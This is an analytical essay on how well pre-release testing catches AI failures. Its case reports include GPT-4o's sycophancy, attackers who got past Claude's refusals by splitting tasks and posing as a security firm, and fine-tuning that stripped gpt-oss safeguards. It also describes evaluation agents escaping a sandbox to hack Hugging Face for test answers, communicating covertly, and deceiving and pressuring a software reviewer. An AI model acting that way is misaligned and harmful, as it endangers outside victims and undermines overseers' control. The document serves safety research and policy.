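Despite these problems, progress has often been steady enough to extrapolate. METR found that exponential growth fitted its time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that shoots towards infinity. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4 without producing any very large jumps. The time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer term.

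Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but a single straight line best fit the fourth. The fourth measure allowed models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, and developers had not been training models for those conditions. The blogger nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) looked at companies separately and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's trend was close to a straight line before and after the change.

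Overall capability has therefore looked more like steady progress with occasional changes of speed than a series of jumps. This is better for early warning because a developer still has some time after the rate changes, but the developer needs results from several models to recognise the new rate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, three models span five months, more than a third of the 14-month warning in the example. A steady average can also hide a sudden change in one dangerous ability.

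How much warning we get in future also depends on why progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic in late 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If so, better models could keep shortening the warning time for every other danger. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was getting the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier, in which case the rate of progress might settle at its new level.

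Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic crosses its capability threshold for this kind of acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's definition that Anthropic had apparently already met it.

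## Case reports: failures found after public release

Testing and forecasting miss some faults, which people discover only once a model is in use. A report of such a case is stronger evidence of harm than a test score, because the failure happened in real use. Readers can learn more about testing from the report if the developer also discloses what it checked before release, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

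### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The fault was sycophancy, an excessive tendency to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, OpenAI ran the update through standard sets of test questions and safety tests, and had expert staff try it out. It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The new model generally did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

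None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and it chose to release the model.

The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

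OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so it partly measured the approval that the model had been trained to win. The same problem arises in Wentworth's example of the error dashboard.

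A better test would almost certainly have found this fault. It was common enough that OpenAI recognised it within three days, and prompts that a good adviser would answer by disagreeing should have exposed it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

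The promise to listen to testers is harder to evaluate, because OpenAI's account omits how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. In April the testers noticed something that nobody was measuring, which is what a developer most needs from them. But if they felt uneasy about most updates, their unease in April was weak evidence, and acting on such unease every time would delay many good releases.

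### Misuse found by monitoring

OpenAI's users complained about GPT-4o, but people who successfully misuse a model have no reason to tell its developer, so developers have to look for them. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies show criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

Anthropic described one such case in November 2025. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Over about ten days, the company investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

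Anthropic had tested its models' hacking abilities before release and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The attackers got past the refusals by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and by telling the model it was working for a security company testing its clients' defences. Evaluators could have tried the same trick before release and might well have found that it worked. Fixing the weakness would have been harder, because real security companies make the same requests, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to defenders. The attack was easier to recognise by monitoring the pattern of requests over time, which a test of single replies cannot reveal.

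Claude also made errors that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Even if every detail is right, the account covers only an operation that Anthropic caught. Monitoring, like pre-release testing, can miss things, and nobody outside the company can estimate how often from the cases it caught. Banning the accounts also could not recover anything the attackers had already taken.

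### Harm that builds up slowly

Many people noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it affected ordinary conversations. Long use of a chatbot might also gradually deepen a person's delusions or despair. Such harm would be much harder to detect, before or after release, because it would be rare and would resemble illness with other causes.

As an invented example, suppose that 30 in every 10,000 people have a mental health crisis in a given year, and that heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 31. If a developer watched 1,000 heavy users for a month before release, it would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a crisis that the chatbot had caused. Among 100 million heavy users, the chatbot would cause 10,000 extra crises a year, but they would be mixed in with 300,000 that would have happened anyway. Researchers would need a year-long randomised trial with nearly five million people in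 each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could not simply compare heavy users with everyone else, because people who are already unwell may use chatbots more.

The model's own behaviour may also get worse as a conversation goes on. After a teenager's death in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the model's safety training may degrade over many messages, as Ars Technica reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but much later give an answer that breaks its rules. A test of only the first reply would miss the later failure. Deployment simulation includes long conversations, but the new model writes only the last reply, so the method cannot show that model drawing someone into a delusion step by step.

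Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that some failures also weaken people's ability to notice them. After many satisfactory experiences, users may rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies, and severe failures are too rare to correct their impression. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this is. But this would affect the kind of feedback that misled OpenAI in April 2025, since users might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that confirms their false belief.

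### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Much of the public information about slow harms comes from court documents. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas.

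There are also many private suits. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), a user named Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT caused him to experience delusions, although he had no history of mental illness, and that he suffered serious financial, reputational and emotional harm as a result. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's complaint cites the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. The lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. It is for a court to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to his death and whether OpenAI is liable.

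The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent accounts. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits on the same day and had already filed a dozen. Court filings can reveal conversations that nobody outside the company would otherwise see, but lawyers choose the cases that best support their claims.

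OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers it introduced in August 2026. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company also said teenagers who use ChatGPT spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

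These figures describe typical use, but the alleged harms mostly concern unusual use. If 99 teenagers in 100 spent ten minutes a day with ChatGPT and the other spent five hours, the average would still be under 13 minutes. The average can therefore be low even when a small group uses ChatGPT very heavily. A developer would learn more about the risk by publishing how use is distributed.

The two sides dispute whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, and what the cases reveal about testing depends on the answer. The plaintiffs argue that it could have, and Tech Justice Law calls the harm "the predictable result" of deliberate design choices. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges that OpenAI spent only one week evaluating GPT-4o before its original release in 2024 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally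 overruled safety staff who wanted longer. If a court accepts this, the cases will mainly be evidence of what happens when a company tests too little. They would be better evidence of what careful testing misses if OpenAI turned out to have looked for these harms properly and found nothing.

OpenAI created new tests after the problems became public. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

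OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the score of 27% makes the old model look worse than it usually was. The improvement also comes partly from fixing known examples, and the tests measure what the model says rather than how it affects the person reading it.

In May 2026, two years after GPT-4o's first release, OpenAI was still adding ways to recognise risk that emerges over time (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). The correction loop has worked in that reported failures became new tests and safeguards. But this has taken years, compared with days for the April update, and people may have been harmed in the meantime.

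### Releases that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI could do none of this for a model that people had already downloaded. It faced this problem in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. OpenAI had trained both to refuse dangerous requests, but knew that users could train them further. Before release, it trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It concluded that even these versions did not reach its "High" capability threshold.

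Within about two weeks, the researcher Jack Morris published a version of the smaller model that he had trained a modest amount further, undoing much of its training to behave as a safe assistant. Other people shared versions that rarely refused requests. These releases were unsurprising and did not show that OpenAI's test had failed, because OpenAI had tested what the model could do without its safeguards, which is the right thing to test when anyone can remove them.

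However, the result has to stay correct for as long as anyone has a copy of the models, and users can continue to improve them with the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. If that makes a model dangerous, someone other than OpenAI has to reduce the danger, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening DNA orders.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. If the group that Anthropic caught had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would have had no accounts to monitor or ban, and the first sign of trouble would have been the break-ins. Failures of open-weight models may therefore be under-reported compared with those of company-hosted models.

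Developers of open-weight models also have fewer options when a test result is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that plans to publish weights cannot rely on safeguards in this way, so the equivalent precaution is to keep the weights private until it is more certain about the risk.

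### Failures without a denominator

These cases show that testing misses some faults, but they cannot show how often. When testing finds a fault and the developer fixes it, there is no incident to report. A collection of incidents therefore contains only the cases in which prevention failed, which makes testing look less effective than it is.

OpenAI says that it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If the April update was one of them, OpenAI had to withdraw one in five. With so few updates, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying withdrawal rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

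Incident databases collect many more cases. Volunteers and editors add news reports to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. AI use and journalists' interest in AI also grew quickly that year, so incidents per user could have risen or fallen. Both databases depend on someone recognising that AI was involved, which is easier for a fake video than for a decline in someone's mental health.

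Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded incidents by comparing two databases. Suppose one database contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 150/0.3, or 500, of which 210 are in neither database. This method works only if the databases are independent. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers will overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. Even a perfect count of incidents would not include those that testing prevented.

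Developers can get a better denominator from their own usage records. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal intent. Even at ChatGPT's April 2025 total of 500 million weekly users, these percentages would amount to about 350,000 and 750,000 people a week.

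These are estimates of how many people might be vulnerable, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Most of them might have been just as unwell without it, and some may have got help because of it. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would also have to know how often the model replied badly to these people and how much difference a bad reply made. It can measure the first by grading conversations, but the second is much harder to measure, for the same reasons that slow harms are hard to detect.

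To estimate how well its testing works, a developer would have to record the faults found before and after release. If testing caught 45 serious faults and users later found five more, testing would have caught 90% of the known serious faults. Publishing this record would let outsiders compare developers, if the developers counted faults in the same way. The percentage would tend to be too high at first because it leaves out faults nobody has found yet, and those that cause harm slowly would be counted last.

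## Case reports: failures during testing and internal use

Developers train and test a model inside the company, and often use it to write code, well before the public can use it. A test at the point of release comes too late to prevent harm during that period, and may never happen for a model the developer doesn't plan to release. In July 2026, such a model led an attack on another company during a dangerous-capability evaluation.

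### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards in customers' versions, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

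On 8 July, agents running on these models began to get out onto the internet. They were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Over the following days they broke into dozens of its servers. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents obtained passwords and other credentials, limited internal data and four private collections of code. They also used other people's accounts on a few more services and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

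The attack did not improve the agents' scores, since most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader required. They continued the attack because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

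OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and communicate with other agents through an unauthorised channel. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the leaders handling it did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack.

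After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

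OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate after studying the attack, so the monitoring may be slower to detect a different kind of failure. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

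On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's reviewer, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found that no harm had resulted, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

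AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, which meant they did not have to break out of anything. It had not explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. That does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

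Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That rate is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the misbehavior came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it announced that it could resume most testing after making three changes:

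- It tightened its controls on internet access, which evaluators now have to justify.
- It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions while a test is running.
- It changed how it designs tests and their surroundings, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December AISI had tested OpenAI's newest models on its most difficult simulated network, and the models had beaten it.

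Other evaluators had accidents too. In August, OpenAI (2026) described a test in which the security company Irregular had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed three incidents that it also blamed on a misconfigured outside test environment. According to Reuters, Anthropic then suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more incidents in October, more than two months after evaluators had learned of the danger. Agents in an outside evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, but did not reach private data.

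### Why a realistic test is dangerous

Isolating every test from the outside world would prevent most of these accidents but make the results less informative. Real attackers can use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it is. An obviously artificial environment also makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators therefore have good reasons to give a model real access, even though more access lets it do more damage.

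Removing the safeguards creates the same problem. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The version in the test can therefore be much more dangerous than the product. But evaluators can't test only the product, because anyone who stole the weights would not keep the safeguards.

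Hard tasks add to the risk, but evaluators need them because strong models solve nearly all the easy ones. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. An agent stuck on an impossible task has more reason to look for a way round it. Evaluators can check that each task has a solution, as AISI now does, but this is hardest for the most difficult tasks, which they need for testing the strongest models.

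Simulation avoids some of the danger because there are no real victims. AISI built a simulated test of the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. But Astra often mentions that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently towards real victims.

Evaluators can compromise by letting the model reach only the outside services it needs, while a monitor watches and can cut it off. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, doubts that any such arrangement will last, because it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). For today's models, ordinary precautions would still help a lot. The agents at AISI and Irregular used access that the evaluators had left open, and only OpenAI's had to find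 unknown weaknesses to get out.

### Assessing models earlier

Eighteen months earlier, METR had warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a model can endanger outsiders while its developer is still keeping it private. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might pursue aims that nobody gave it. METR contrasted this with cars, which are crash-tested before they go on sale because the main danger is to the people who buy them. It still considered testing AI models before release necessary, but recommended that developers also test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and protect its weights.

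Earlier testing alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a test triggered it. The agents had also started probing OpenAI's systems in May, during training. Containment and monitoring therefore have to be ready before the first test and, for a sufficiently capable model, before training ends.

In 2026 METR tried assessing whole companies instead of individual models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, along with confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected agents to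 get better at this within months.

The July attack was consistent with that forecast, although OpenAI had started the agents itself. They spent days doing things nobody had authorised, and OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening.

METR considers periodic assessment much more promising for misalignment risks than judging one model at its release. It also covers models that will never be released. But the interval between assessments matters. OpenAI began the research model's reinforcement learning in May or June and shut the model down in July, between METR's first assessment, which ended in March, and its next, tentatively planned for late 2026.

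Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the training itself, because a finished model might be good at hiding aims that a half-trained version showed openly. Evaluators could test these intermediate versions, inspect the data and rewards used in training, or review how the developer responded to warning signs, which could show whether repeated retraining had merely hidden a problem. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it plans to carry out such assessments itself.

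OpenAI's investigation gives the proposal some support. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as training went on. Someone looking for these trends could have seen them before the hacking tests began.

A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses that nobody could have looked for with access to the model alone.

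### Cost, secrecy and independence

All of this takes time and money. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model, down from weeks, and often share a connection that limits how much they can run. Chris Canal, who heads an evaluation company, said that a responsible version of one hacking test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Apollo argues that examining a training run need not delay a release, because evaluators can work during training. The developer would still have to spare staff to help them.

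Developers also worry about leaks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access only to what the evaluator needs, and secure reading rooms. These work better for a huge dataset, which a developer can keep on its own machines, than for a training method that takes one sentence to explain. An evaluator can remember the method, and then only a confidentiality agreement protects it.

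The summer's accidents are another argument against letting outside organisations run models without safeguards. Each organisation is one more place a model could escape from, and a small evaluator may have weaker security than the developer. Having outsiders work on the developer's systems would reduce this risk, although OpenAI's own systems failed in July.

Independence is harder to secure, because companies give access voluntarily and an evaluator that can lose it at any time has a reason to be tactful. METR allowed the four companies to remove confidential details from its assessment, and to withdraw without anyone being told. It also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give AISI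 their new models to test. AISI did later test OpenAI's.

Evaluators sometimes disagree with developers in public. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessment can complement a company's own safety processes but not replace them. That seems right for daily monitoring, since a visiting evaluator would probably not have been on duty when the alert came on 27 June. The Forum's position is a weaker argument against letting outsiders judge whether those processes work.

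### Whether these were survivable failures

Optimists such as Barak expected small failures to come before catastrophic ones, and these incidents fit that expectation. The damage was limited, and within weeks developers and evaluators had stopped tests and changed how they ran them. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI's agents had also written openly about what they were doing, which helped investigators reconstruct the attack.

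Barak also feared that people might explain such failures away, and OpenAI nearly did. It saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but stopped the tests for good only after its agents had broken into another company. At AISI, the outcome depended partly on a stranger's refusal to approve a piece of code, so evaluators can't count on the next failure being as small.

The incidents provide much less evidence about the failures that worry Yudkowsky most, in which a model behaves well until it can win. OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, and the company found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers as well as the automated grader. The agent in AISI's most serious case did try to deceive people, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, but its aim was to complete its assigned task. In its spring assessment, METR found that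 agents often deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish a hard task, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

How useful the failures were also depends on whether the remedies work on stronger models. The early evidence from GPT-6 Astra is mixed. Apollo Research found that it falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a month after OpenAI announced its new alignment training, AISI found that Astra attacked simulated software projects more often than its predecessors.

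## Evidence from other technologies

AI developers have only a few years of failures to learn from, while older industries have decades of records. Those records can show how much of a technology's safety came from testing before release and how much came from failures in use. They are a good guide to AI only if AI models share the properties that made tests of older technologies informative.

### Medicines

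A company developing a new drug usually tests it on cells and animals, then in small doses on a few dozen people, then on hundreds of patients, and finally on a thousand or more. Each stage begins only after the previous one has gone well, so a drug that harms one person in ten injures a few volunteers instead of thousands of patients.

Some drug harms still appear only after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010 (summarised in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn, received a new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or prompted a safety communication. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years (Janet Fricker, ecancer).

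Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and about 99% of the drugs were safe enough to stay on the market. Testing beforehand was therefore a good guide to whether a drug was fit to sell. It was worse at showing who should avoid the drug and what doctors should watch for, and much of that was learned from use.

Trials miss these harms mainly because they are small and short. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. If *n* people take a medicine and none suffers a particular side effect, drug safety specialists put the upper limit on its rate at 3/*n*, as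 *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The same limit applies to an AI model's failure rate when *n* test conversations produce no failures.

| Type of medicine (some overlap) | Median number of people studied | Highest rate at which an unseen side effect could occur |
|---|---|---|
| For rare diseases | 333 | 1 in 110 |
| For cancer | 588 | 1 in 200 |
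| Not for rare diseases | 1,787 | 1 in 600 |
| Vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 |

A drug side effect that affects one person in 10,000 has about a 16% chance of appearing at least once among 1,787 people. If a million people took the drug, about 100 would have the side effect.

Side effects that resemble ordinary illness are even harder to detect, and so are slow harms from chatbots. If a drug raised the yearly rate of heart attacks from 10 to 15 per 1,000 patients, a year-long trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo would have about a one-in-six chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

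For drugs that people take long-term, a 1994 international guideline recommends testing in at least 1,000 people in total, with 300 followed for six months and 100 for a year. An effect that takes a year to develop could affect 3% of patients and still not appear among those 100. Bouwman and colleagues note that the guideline includes no rationale for its patient numbers. Regulators also look for harms after approval, and 82% of the 498 medicines came with plans for extra safety monitoring at that stage.

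The FDA also approves some drugs early, on less evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way (69%) later had a safety action. That is about twice the rate Downing and colleagues found, but their study did not count additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which made up most of these actions. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%), so the higher overall rate does not show that early approval was more dangerous.

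Drug trials work as well as they do partly because a drug stays the same after approval and affects later patients much as it affected earlier ones. A bad reaction also rarely harms anyone except the patient. AI developers that host their own models can increase exposure gradually, as drug trials do, by letting in a few users at a time. But people keep finding new uses for a model, and one person's misuse can hurt many others. Developers also replace models much faster than drug companies replace drugs, so if a harm took 4.2 years to notice, the model could have been replaced many times by then.

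### Spacecraft

Engineers usually can't visit a spacecraft to repair it, so they depend more on testing before launch. Yudkowsky uses two lost Mars probes to argue that even careful preparation may not be enough, but NASA's records only partly support his argument.

The Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976, finished its main mission that November and kept working for another six years. According to NASA, a faulty command from Earth cut off communications on 11 November 1982. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes how the command, part of an update meant to help the ageing battery, accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna.

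The engineers had corrected faults mainly by sending updates, and this fault left the lander unable to receive them. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a statement from the lander's operator, describes months of failed commands based on detailed studies of what might have gone wrong. NASA had expected the mission to continue through 1994, so without the update the lander might have returned more than a decade of further data, if its battery had lasted.

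An update to an AI model could likewise damage the means of correcting it, for example by making the model better at evading its monitors. But the developer can test the update on a copy first and keep the old version, which the Viking engineers could not do with a lander on Mars.

The Mars Observer spacecraft failed before it could begin its main task. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact 11 months later, three days before it was due to start entering orbit. The spacecraft had switched off its transmitter while it pressurised its fuel tanks, and NASA never regained contact. Investigators had no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure. They examined 59 possible causes and could not prove any of them (NASA, *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report*, 1993).

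The board thought the most probable cause was a slow leak. The engines burned a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. During the long flight, some oxidiser probably seeped through valves meant to hold it back and condensed in cold tubing. The helium used to pressurise the tanks would then have pushed it into a line containing fuel. The reaction could have burst the line, and the escaping gas could have sent the spacecraft into a spin it could not recover from.

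Tests after the loss suggested that one or two grams of oxidiser could have leaked even through valves in good condition. In simulations, 0.2 grams was enough to heat the tubing within a millisecond to a temperature at which it loses its strength. But when researchers mixed the two liquids in similar tubing, most trials produced no surge in pressure, so the explanation remains uncertain.

The valves had a good record on satellites orbiting the Earth, where the lines stay warm and the valves don't have to prevent leaks for long. On the way to Mars, they had to prevent leaks for 11 months in the cold. The board called this a "heritage trap" because engineers had trusted a record that came from different conditions.

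Yudkowsky points out that tests on Earth could not have reproduced the flight conditions exactly. They could not have reproduced weightlessness, but investigators found the leakage by testing identical valves on the ground for a few hundred hours. NASA could have run the same test before launch if someone had thought of it. The loss is therefore at least as much evidence of incomplete threat modelling as of the limits of testing.

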